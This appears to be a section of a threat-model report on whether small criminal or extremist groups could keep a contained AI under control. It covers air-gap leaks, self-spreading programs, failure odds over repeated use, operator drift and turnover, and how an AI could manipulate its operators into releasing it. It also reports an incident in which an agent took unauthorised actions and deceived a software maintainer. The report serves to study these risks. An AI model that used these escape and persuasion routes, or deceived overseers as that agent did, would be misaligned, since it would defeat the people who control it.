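### Material the carriers cannot check

A member of the ring can tell whether a draft letter is in good English and asks for the right thing, and he can remove anything that looks like an address, a password or a string of code. But he can't tell why the AI chose one wording over another, or what it is trying to achieve with several thousand letters to several hundred people. Each letter might be harmless to the ring while the correspondence as a whole served some purpose of the AI's. If one of the recipients agreed to do something for the AI, the ring would have to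 recognise the arrangement from fragments spread over weeks and among ten readers.

Programs are harder to judge than letters. If a competent member can carefully examine 300 lines of code an hour, a 6,000-line program would take him twenty hours, compared with the ten minutes assumed for an exchange. He would also be looking for faults that a better programmer may have deliberately hidden. The group could first run the program on a spare computer, which would show whether it did its job there, but not what it might do on a different machine or a month later.

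A tired or busy member will probably run software if it seems to work, as most people do. The kidnapped engineer's captors at least knew they couldn't read the drawings, whereas someone who has carried a thousand harmless files across the air gap may forget that he never understood any of them.

Incoming messages also create risks, because the ring's AI reads whatever strangers write back, and some of those strangers may be police officers or rival criminals. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in text they read, so an outsider might influence a system that has never been online. The drive can also bring in malicious software. And every batch of replies gives the AI more information about how people respond to it, which is the inward leak that Chalmers wanted to prevent. The ring can't prevent this leak, because the AI has to read the replies to answer them.

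A group might try to get around this conflict by using two systems. The AGI would stay offline and write instructions, and an ordinary language model would carry them out online at full speed. The weaker model would be easier to watch, and losing a copy of it would matter much less. But members would still have to carry the AGI's instructions across the air gap, and if they can't judge those instructions, the weaker model will repeat any hidden flaw in them thousands of times. The group must also control both systems and what passes between them. Yampolskiy holds that several AIs are harder to make safe than one.

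This arrangement would suit the fraud ring best where the instructions are short and routine, such as a standard reply in six languages. A member could read instructions like these, but the ring would hardly need an AGI to write them.

### Programs sent out to act alone

The most effective way to reduce the number of trips is to get more done with each delivery. Instead of carrying 200 messages out one after another, a member could carry out one program, written by the AI, that handles all 200 steps itself. The program would work quickly online while the AI stayed behind its air gap, so the group would seem able to keep the gap and still use the AI at speed.

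The group has given up control of the program, which is now outside the air gap and acts without the AI or the members. If the program also spreads from one computer to another, the members may be unable to stop it, as has already happened to human programmers.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to the FBI, a friend later told a reporter that Morris had meant it as a harmless experiment and that it spread because of a programming error.

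Morris designed the worm to use little computing time and not to accumulate copies on any one machine, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit decision that upheld his conviction. He then loosened the limit on copying because he feared that other programmers would use it to stop the worm. He badly underestimated how often the looser rule would apply, so the worm copied itself far more than he expected, and computers around the country crashed or stopped responding.

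When he saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. It arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network that carried the message.

The worm infected up to 6,000 of the network's more than 60,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. It did no permanent damage, but GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread. The estimated cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site, according to the Second Circuit's judgment. Estimates of the total damage ranged from $100,000 to millions of dollars, according to *The Morris Worm*, and some institutions stayed off the network for as long as a week.

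NotPetya, a program that made infected computers unusable, did much more harm. In June 2017 it spread from Ukraine to companies in many countries, including the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied it. The White House said in 2018 that NotPetya had caused billions of dollars in damage and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

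Outsiders can't be sure how far the attackers meant the malware to spread. Ukraine was clearly the main target, and they may not have cared whether it hit anyone else. But the Russian oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the same day, and it is hard to see why the Russian military would have wanted that. If the attribution is right, even a state with professional programmers released malware that it could not confine to its enemy.

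The comparison with an AGI has limits. Both worms were fixed programs that had no goals of their own and could not learn or change their plans. They got out of control because their authors misjudged them or didn't care, while the fear about a contained AI is that it may want to get out. Nobody had tried to contain the worms either. Their authors released them on purpose, so these cases are evidence of what happens after people choose to carry something across an air gap, not of whether the gap holds.

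They are also famous because they spread so far. Many malicious programs have presumably done roughly what their authors wanted and attracted less attention. An AI that was a better programmer than Morris might write one that stayed within its limits, if it had been told to and was willing. But Morris misjudged how his program would behave on the real network, and an AI behind an air gap could easily make the same kind of mistake. It has never seen that network as it is today, and knows only what its training data contained and what members have brought in.

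An unaligned AI might also write a program that does exactly what the AI intended but not what the members think it does. Morris knew what he had written and could tell others how to stop it, but members who carried a program they couldn't read across the air gap would have to ask the AI how to stop it.

The three groups would fear such a program to different degrees. It might attack the fraud ring's own bank or draw the attention of several police forces at once. An armed group with a political aim could lose its supporters if the program disabled hospitals on its own side. The omnicidal cell wouldn't mind if a program spread too far, so it has the least reason of the three to insist on being able to recall one. But it would still want the program to do what it intended, and with five people to read the code, it probably wouldn't discover a problem until afterwards.

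## Whether limits hold over months of use

Even if a group starts with a sound container, sensible permissions and rules that everybody follows, those limits can fail months later. Repeated use gives even unchanged limits more chances to fail. In practice the limits will also change, because people get used to risks, quarrel, leave, and sometimes have to move everything in a hurry.

### The chance of at least one failure

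Let *p* be the chance that the limits fail in a single use. They then hold in that use with probability 1 − *p*. If one use has no influence on the next, they hold in all of *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of failure in a single use, is one in a thousand and the group uses the system a thousand times, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Failure isn't certain because one failure is only the average, and some groups would have two or three while others had none. If *p* is one in ten thousand, the chance over the same number of uses is about 10%.

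The same container would give the armed group and the fraud ring very different results.

| Pattern of use | Uses | Chance of a failure if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a failure if *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed group, one job a day for a year | 365 | 31% | 4% |
| Armed group, one job a day for ten years | 3,650 | 97% | 31% |
| Fraud ring, a thousand jobs a day, first day | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
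| Fraud ring, a thousand jobs a day, thirty days | 30,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

These figures include failures of any size. If only one failure in ten were irreparable, a group could calculate its chance of an irreparable failure by replacing *p* with *p*/10 in the formula.

Each "use" also has to involve roughly the same amount of exposure. The omnicidal cell has a single project, but it can't count six months of continuous running as one use. If the limits had a one in ten thousand chance of failing each hour, they would have about a 35% chance of failing at least once in those six months.

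Assuming that uses are independent can overstate the danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the container has a flaw the AI will exploit at once, and that otherwise the container is perfect. The chance of failure is then 10% after one use and still 10% after a thousand. Long use adds little risk for a group whose risk lies mostly in the original design. But this group began with a sound design, so most of its remaining risk comes from things that can go wrong on any day, such as a tired watcher or a cable in the wrong socket.

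The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. If the AI learns about its surroundings and *p* rises steadily from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand over the first thousand uses, the chance of a failure in that time is about 42%. If the operators learn instead, and their repairs bring *p* down steadily from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, the chance is also 42%. Over the next thousand uses, however, the first group faces a 63% chance of failure and the second about 10%. Operators can learn only from failures they notice. The first group could stop its AI from learning by wiping the machine after each job.

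No group would know its own *p*, and it could easily read too much into a clean record. A group with a *p* of three in a thousand would still get through a thousand uses without a failure about 5% of the time, and would then have a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand. To rule out a *p* above one in ten thousand with 95% confidence, a group would need about 30,000 clean uses, and it would have to be sure that it hadn't missed any failures.

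Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, expects any confinement of a powerful AI to fail eventually and concludes that strict confinement might work only if people use the system a limited number of times. The armed group could stay within such a limit by saving its questions for its most important work, but the ring could not, because its business depends on heavy use.

### Shortcuts that become rules

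The operators can also raise *p* without meaning to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after lift-off in 1986, killing its crew of seven. She called it the normalisation of deviance, which she defined as "the gradual process through which unacceptable practice or standards become acceptable" (quoted in Flight Safety Australia, 2017).

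Rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters had caused problems on earlier flights. Engineers examined each shuttle after it returned, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. Because the shuttles kept coming back, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. At each review it compared the seals with what it had accepted at the previous one, so the standard slipped over the years without anyone deciding to lower it. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). Managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C).

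Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and consistently followed it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. A group can drift in this way even if none of its members are reckless.

Suppose the armed group has a rule that two members must be present whenever anyone carries a drive out of the AI's room. One of them falls ill, the other goes alone, and nothing happens. By spring, going alone is normal, and members are asking whether someone has to read every file on a busy day. If the first shortcut raised *p*, the chance of a failure per use, from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, the group would still have about a 90% chance of no failure in the next hundred uses. Its members would almost certainly conclude that the rule had been unnecessary.

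NASA's engineers could at least examine the shuttle after it returned. A hostile AI that noticed a shortcut would have good reason to hide that until it could gain something worth the risk, so the group might get no warning before a serious failure. Good containment may even encourage the drift. Turchin compares containment to helmets, which he says make motorcyclists ride faster, and warns that owners of an elaborate system may feel safe enough to try more dangerous things.

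### Who would object

Auditors and regulators watch lawful organisations for drift, and staff can report dangers to outsiders. These checks don't always work. NASA lost a second shuttle and seven more people in 2003, and the board that investigated, on which Vaughan sat, reached conclusions similar to those about the first loss. Procedures and expert staff didn't prevent a repetition at NASA, so a gang's lack of them may matter less than one would expect. But public inquiries did make NASA compare its habits with a standard set by outsiders. A gang member who reports a broken rule to an outsider is confessing to a crime and informing on people who may be violent.

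Secrecy makes this worse. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, mentions secrecy between departments and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results among the faults in Vaughan's account.

Criminal groups have managers, and some have many. Conti, a Russian-speaking gang, extorted money with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Check Point Research describes it as a company in all but name, with a human resources department, a hiring process and bonuses. Its leaders constantly demanded reports from their staff, but they wanted to know whether the work was getting done. A manager who asks only that will be glad to see people drop a safety rule that slows the work.

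A group can fail to enforce a rule when enforcing it would lose money, as happened with LockBit, another ransomware group. LockBit rented its software to outside criminals, called affiliates, for a share of their takings. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, said the attacker had "violated our rules" and announced his expulsion. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that he remained an active affiliate and prepared another 127 attacks. The agency knew this only because it had taken over LockBit's systems. The rule existed to protect LockBit's reputation rather than its members' safety. A group might enforce a rule more strictly if it protected the members themselves, but outsiders could not tell whether it did.

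### Turnover and neglected upkeep at Conti

In early 2022, soon after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published its internal chats. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, analysed 168,740 messages sent among 450 accounts over about twenty months. Conti had plenty of money. *Money Over Morals* (2023) traced about $104 million of income to Conti and Ryuk, an older ransomware operation that many researchers consider the same business.

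Even so, Conti had trouble keeping staff. Krebs on Security (2022), a news site on computer crime, reports that most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for dull work and that many low-level workers left or burned out. The gang had 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on the payroll twelve days later. It dismissed many people at once several times, as a precaution after security breaches, and rival gangs openly approached some of its best members.

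Cornell and colleagues found four distinct phases in the record. Patterns of who wrote to whom in different fortnights had an average correlation of 0.43 within a phase and 0.09 between phases. Some of the difference between phases may come from the same people using new names, because Conti made everyone choose a new nickname in early 2021. The most active accounts were consistently present within each phase, while less active ones kept appearing throughout.

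Turnover would disrupt containment because people who make rules often leave without passing on the reasons for them. Newcomers learn the group's current practices, including its shortcuts, and take them as the standard. The group also has to revoke the access of everyone who leaves, and a former member who knows how the container works, or who has kept a copy of the AI, may now be working for a competitor. A group like Conti could entrust the container only to its long-standing core members. The armed group has only three or four members who can run the system, so a single arrest would remove at least a quarter of them.

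A group's core members can also leave. The Intercept (2022) reports that on 21 February 2022 Conti told its staff that the boss had gone into hiding, that the group couldn't pay everyone and that they should take two or three months off. Active operations stopped, but one of the chat servers stayed on. An AI on a server like that would have kept running with nobody responsible for it, unless someone had remembered to switch it off.

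Conti also neglected ordinary upkeep. Krebs on Security found that several times a week someone was pleading for money to pay an overdue bill for servers or internet addresses. The gang repeatedly lost control of infected computers through simple oversights. In September 2020 an employee admitted that they had forgotten to renew an address and had probably lost a whole set of machines. Conti made these mistakes even though the machines could not try to escape its control and it very much wanted to keep the income from them, so a safety measure that earns nothing would be even easier to forget.

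### Forced moves

Criminal groups often can't choose when they rebuild their equipment. In September 2020 the US National Security Agency seized control of Trickbot, a network of infected computers that Conti used, and Krebs on Security reports that Conti needed several weeks to rebuild. Conti reorganised again in January 2021, after police from several countries took over Emotet, another network it relied on. In March 2022, according to Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), Conti began taking down the equipment exposed by the leak of its chats, and was back to normal within about a week.

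A move that looks orderly can still take weeks. On 22 October 2021, one Conti member told colleagues to switch to a new address for the chat server or lose their connection. He and his correspondents exchanged 168 copies of the message, 139 of them within four minutes. Cornell and colleagues place the main change in the network around 1 December, nearly six weeks later, because some very active members kept using the old server. They treat that date as approximate, and they can't see what members were already doing on the new server.

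In February 2024, after about four years of LockBit attacks, police revealed that they had infiltrated the group. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group* (2024) says that investigators took over the system from which affiliates ran their attacks and obtained its source code. Europol counted 34 seized servers in eight countries, according to Krebs on Security (2024). ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that LockBit said it recovered in four days, during which it fixed its software to work with an updated version of another program. By May, LockBit was running at limited capacity, and the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69.

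Four days is very little time to rebuild a container for an AGI and check every setting, though it may be enough to reopen a website. Several of the laboratories' failures in 2026 began with network mistakes that people made under much less pressure. A group with an air gap would also have to carry the AI out of the room on a drive, which the gap was meant to prevent. For a while, two copies might exist, one on a machine the group had abandoned.

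Conti made roughly four hurried moves in twenty months. If each carried a one in twenty chance of a failure, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one failure across the four would be about 19%.

If the police arrived first, they would take charge of the machine but might not know what was on it. An officer who connected it to a network to examine it could end years of careful isolation.

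### Disputes and informers

Containment often depends on two people agreeing before anything leaves the room, which is hard if each suspects the other of working for the police. *Unveiling the Fallout*, the security company Trend Micro's account of LockBit's troubles, reports that the police hinted they had been in contact with LockBit's leader, and within an hour people on the messaging service Telegram were repeating that he was an informer. The two main criminal forums had already banned him, and someone who claimed to be an affiliate accused him of cheating.

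Conti's private records became public in a leak, but the leak is uncertain evidence of an internal quarrel because accounts of the leaker differ. Cornell and colleagues attribute it to an apparent insider, while the security expert Alex Holden told Krebs on Security that the leaker was a Ukrainian researcher who had never been a Conti affiliate.

If a group with a contained AI quarrelled, the losing side might take a copy and run it elsewhere with fewer limits, since a splinter group would have even fewer people. The group might also shut out a suspected informer who was the only member who understood the container. The omnicidal cell has fewer members who could quarrel, but it has only one gifted engineer and would be unlikely to survive losing that person.

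### Criminals who stay careful for years

Conti and LockBit may make malicious groups look less disciplined than they usually are. They are well known because their secrets came out, and more disciplined groups have presumably attracted less attention. Even LockBit's leader, who offered $10 million to anyone who could reveal his identity, stayed anonymous from the group's appearance in September 2019 until May 2024. The risk of prison was apparently enough to keep him careful for more than four years.

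Conti could also be vigilant. Its leaders noticed that something was badly wrong with Trickbot a few hours after the NSA's operation began, while OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing in the summer of 2026. The gang staggered its shifts so that somebody was on duty day and night, and one team repeated the same dull tests on the gang's software about every four hours. People who can keep that up for months could in principle watch an AI for just as long.

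This discipline would carry over to an AI only in part. A group that fears the police and a group that fears its own system both want few connections and few people with access. But hiding from the police also means deleting records, moving machines and telling members as little as possible, whereas containing an AI requires full records, a machine that stays in place and members who know what the AI should be doing. The security company BreachQuest found that Conti kept new employees' work vague so that they wouldn't understand the organisation, according to E-Commerce Times. That protects a gang from informers but makes its members worse at monitoring an AI. van de Sandt (2021), a police officer and researcher, found that the measures cybercriminals use to protect themselves frequently depart from accepted security standards.

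Criminals also learn about the police from other people's arrests. After LockBit's fall, Trend Micro noticed rival groups trying to find out how the police had got in and checking their own defences more closely. Lessons about contained AI would be scarcer, since a gang that lost control of its AI would be very unlikely to publish an account of it. The laboratories' reports would help, but they describe larger systems and different mistakes.

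Operators would also have less motive to stay careful than a gang hiding from the police, because a contained AI is useful every day and it is hard to stay afraid of something that makes them money. LockBit's leader admitted that he grew careless even about the police. He had left his servers' software out of date, apparently for more than six months, far longer than the two weeks RAND allows. According to IT World Canada's *LockBit claims it’s back, blames failure to patch vulnerability for police attack*, he saw an error on the day of the police operation, did little about it and was locked out 14 hours later. "For 5 years of swimming in money I became very lazy," he wrote. Computer Weekly's *LockBit bids to save face after NCA takedown* warns that he was writing to repair his reputation, so laziness may be a more flattering explanation than the true one. But the outdated software fits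 his account, and he had far more reason to fear the police than most operators would have to fear an AI that had never harmed them.

The armed group has the best chance of keeping its limits for years. It already punishes members who breach secrecy, and it could punish those who break the rules for the AI too. Its leaders would have to keep doing this after hundreds of uneventful days, even when members' shortcuts had so far caused no harm.

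## Whether a contained system could manipulate a small, insular team

Operators can break their own rules through haste, habit or quarrels without the AI doing anything, but the AI might also persuade them to. Someone has to read a contained system's answers, and in a small group that person can usually also plug in a cable, copy a file or grant a permission. An air gap doesn't prevent the AI from influencing that person through its answers. Containment therefore depends on the operators too, and an AI that finds no flaw in the software may be able to escape by manipulating them.

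A contained AI could manipulate the team without persuading anyone to release it. It might get a member to run a program he hasn't read, or to keep quiet about an odd log entry. Such requests can sound reasonable, and each one granted weakens the limits a little. The members who monitor the system around the clock also spend the most time reading its output, so the people the group relies on to notice trouble are the most exposed to manipulation.

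### The AI-box role-plays

In the early 2000s, people who proposed boxing an AI often heard that a superhuman AI would talk its way out, and they often replied that they could always say no. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, offered to test this by playing the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, could resolve in advance to refuse whatever he heard. The two would talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him.

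Yudkowsky won the first game, in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and the second, that July, with $20 at stake. He later played three more, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these, lost the next two and stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote out a full set of rules. The gatekeeper must keep talking and can't ignore the screen, but he may resist in any way he likes, including flat refusal. The person playing the AI may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything real. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so tricks don't count. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because readers who saw a winning argument would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them.

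Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging the result. The gatekeepers may have given in to a serious argument about AI, to an appeal to the spirit of the game, or to something so personal that it would work on hardly anyone else. A serious argument about AI might also work on a gang, but an appeal to the spirit of the game would not.

The players were also unusual. Yudkowsky's initial policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. The people who offered him money for the later games seemed to him merely curious, but they had also chosen to play. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had planned to ignore the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a real reason to hold out, and he still favours boxing where it makes sense.

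Even if the players had been a random sample, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Others have played since. One reported three wins and three losses by the end of 2013, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game that the Gatekeeper lost. But people choose which games to play and which to write about, so adding up the published results wouldn't give a meaningful rate. Yudkowsky himself calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

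Yudkowsky's games show that a text conversation can change the mind of someone who had firmly decided to refuse, but not how often this would happen to a gang. A gang member who opened a real box would risk much more than $20, and he could walk away from the screen or ask a friend. But unlike the gatekeepers, he would face an AI that could offer him real money, trick him, and take months instead of an evening. Yudkowsky also suggested versions in which the AI must win over a committee, but he left them for others to try, so his games provide no evidence about teams.

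### Measured persuasion

Researchers have since measured how well AI persuades people, though on much milder questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test so far, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team registered its analysis plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

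In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or human persuader, without being told which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare.

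| Human persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on average. Among those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

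The AI's lead seems to come from the length and speed of its replies. They averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A group could use this by making its system give short, slow answers. The tightest connection limit calculated earlier, about 190 words an hour for a 10-gigabyte model, would allow fewer than four 54-word messages an hour. But the slowed AI still persuaded people about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, so even a terse system might be very persuasive.

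Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that accuracy will therefore depend on whoever builds and deploys the AI, but in a gang, the AI would be misleading those same people.

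In the fourth experiment, participants received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers from a firm that used to work for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that put people in a position closer to an operator's. It gave 120 people four decisions to make with an AI's help, such as which job candidate to hire and how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal and tried to steer the person towards it. Without outside help, people made the choice the AI was steering them towards 65.4% of the time. Some of them would presumably have made that choice anyway, so the figure overstates the AI's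 influence. The decisions were also simulated, and a wrong choice had little consequence for the participants. But for many gangs, giving a helpful assistant a bit more access to a computer is a more realistic danger than a formal plea for freedom.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance and health, and it changed both what people believed and what they did. The results differed by subject and by country, which is a reason not to apply any single percentage to a gang. The studies also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded. A leader who searched the transcripts for flattery and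 threats might therefore flag many harmless conversations and miss one in which the manipulation worked.

### From a donation to a release

People easily give away part of a £1 bonus because it hardly matters to them. Releasing a dangerous system could get an operator killed, and he has presumably been warned that the system may try to persuade him to release it. The participants in these experiments had no such warning and no rule to keep.

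An average shift in opinion is also a poor predictor of whether anyone will act. Suppose an operator's willingness to release the system is 10 out of 100, and he would release it only at 80. A conversation that moved him 13 points would leave him at 23, well short of 80. He would need six such shifts to get there, without any of the effect fading or reversing.

Those shifts had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they no longer detected any effect on donations. They don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because an operator might talk to his AI every day for a year.

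*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports experiments in which people followed an AI's advice less over time once they had seen that it was unreliable. A group that caught its system in a lie would probably become more careful too. But the system could give reliable advice until it had something to gain from deceiving them.

### Reliance and delusion after long use

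Research on prolonged chatbot use covers the months that short experiments leave out, but its participants are ordinary users of commercial products. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and spend less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use rather than resulted from it. Either explanation is bad for a group in hiding, whose members are already cut off from most of the people they used to know.

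Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist in London, and colleagues collected accounts the same year of people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots. Some came to believe that the chatbot was conscious or divine, or that it had revealed a hidden truth. The chatbots often agreed with what the users wrote and built on it. Morrin and colleagues could not say whether a chatbot can cause psychosis in someone who wasn't already vulnerable, and anecdotes can't show how common the problem is.

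OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. At the first rate, only about one in 290 random groups of five users would include someone with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people were ill before they used ChatGPT. People who join a violent group and spend all day with one AI system are also not a random sample, and nobody knows how much higher their rate would be.

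None of these chatbots was trying to escape. Some of the harm apparently came from systems that had learned to be agreeable, and a group that trains its own AI to please its operators might produce the same fault by accident. An operator who thinks of the system as a friend, or as the only one who understands the cause, may start to see its containment as unjust and might release it without being asked.

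### A maintainer who refused

At least one AI agent has pressured a real person outside a persuasion experiment. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July test in which several models attempted a hacking problem 122 times in all. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

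Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI can't say when the agent understood that the people were real, and it has found no resulting harm. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

The refusal shows that an alert person can resist this kind of pressure, but it is a single case, and someone with a 10% chance of giving in would still refuse nine times out of ten. The maintainer also had advantages that an operator lacks. Maintainers of public software are used to checking contributions from strangers, and this one lost nothing by turning one down. An operator has usually asked for the program his system gives him, and his group may be waiting for it.

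### Five members and two rules

How much one person's weakness matters depends on how many team members have to agree before the system gets out and how independently they judge what it tells them.

Suppose five people run a box, and each has a 10% chance of yielding at some point during the project. The figure is invented. If any one of them can release the system, the box holds only if all five resist. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the risk of a release is 41%. If at least three must agree, the risk is the chance that three, four or all five yield:

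10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is under 1%, so the same five people are almost fifty times safer under the second rule.

Both results assume that the members decide independently. If all five think alike, whatever persuades one persuades them all, so the risk is 10% under either rule.

Real teams would mostly fall somewhere in between, because members talk to one another. Suppose the AI tries to persuade each member separately, and those it persuades then argue its case to the others, who trust colleagues more than a machine. If each remaining member now has a 40% chance of being persuaded, the risk that at least three end up in favour is about 24%.

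| How the members judge | Any one can release the system | Three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | Under 1% |
| Independently at first, then those who yield try to persuade the rest | 41% | 24% |
| All alike | 10% | 10% |

When any one member can approve an AI's request alone, a team is safer if its members think alike, because the AI has no odd member out to find. But thinking alike defeats the purpose of a rule that requires several members to agree. A group that requires three people to approve a request but lets its leader decide for all of them gets very little protection from the rule, despite its inconvenience.

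The rule also has to be physically enforced. Cryptographers can split a key so that using it takes at least three of five people. That would protect a stored copy of the system, but it would not stop one person in the room from plugging a cable into the machine while the system is running. In many small groups, one member built the container and could undo it alone, whatever the others had agreed. Smaller favours, such as carrying one unread file out of the container, rarely take three people either, so the 41% is the more realistic starting point for those.

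### What isolation does to a team's judgment

Members of a secret group can't ask an outsider about an odd conversation with their AI. Wachowiak and colleagues measured how much outside advice can help. For half of their participants, a second AI, which could only advise, read the conversation and sent private warnings when it suspected manipulation. The AI trying to steer them succeeded 30.4% of the time with the warnings and 65.4% without them, even though the adviser was the weaker model. But when the AI helping participants was honest, the warnings reduced the share of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points.

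A gang could set up a similar adviser if it found a model it could trust with its secrets. A human friend outside the project might do the job better because he has no stake in its success, but the gang can't tell him about it.

If a group's members share grievances, an AI may be able to persuade all of them with one argument. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that several leading models could substantially strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories when their instructions allowed lying. People trusted the AI more when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. Later corrections reversed the effect, but a closed group may have no one who would supply them. Telling the model to say only true things made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, but a group couldn't count on an unaligned system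 to follow that instruction.

Deference to a leader is probably the most serious weakness. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced his theory of groupthink in 1972, after studying decisions such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. He argued that members of a close group hold back their doubts, take silence for agreement and shield the leader from unwelcome facts. His method was weak, because he chose famous failures and looked for what they had in common, and later tests supported only part of the theory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader pushed his own view early came up with fewer solutions than teams whose leader encouraged discussion. It made no clear difference whether the members already knew one another.

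If that holds for gangs, a leader who announces his opinion first matters more than friendship among the members. An AI that won over such a leader would have won over the group, as in the five-member example when everyone thinks alike. Members of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo deferred to their founder much more than members of any committee Janis studied deferred to their leader.

One open dissenter can make people much less likely to go along with a group. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the length of lines in a room full of actors who gave the same wrong answer, and many went along with it. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they went along only about a quarter as often. A group could appoint someone to argue against every request the AI makes, but a leader who punishes contradiction will struggle to find anyone willing to do it.

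Criminals, however, are used to distrusting people. A fraudster can tell when someone wants something, and a member of an armed group has learned to suspect anyone who is unusually helpful. They may be harder to win over than the volunteers in an experiment. But a member who fears informers may trust the AI more than he trusts his comrades, since it has no ties to the police. The AI could exploit this by casting doubt on the one member who keeps objecting.

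Firm beliefs also offer some protection. An operator who is certain that the AI is only a tool won't be moved by a plea for its freedom. But most members of violent groups hold their firm beliefs about enemies, injustice or God, and an AI could argue that giving it more access would serve those beliefs, without challenging any of them. Donatella della Porta, a sociologist who has studied underground groups of the left, the right and several nationalist and religious movements, describes how life in hiding narrows what members believe and cuts them off from people who might contradict them. They become more certain of their cause, but this doesn't make them better at judging an AI.

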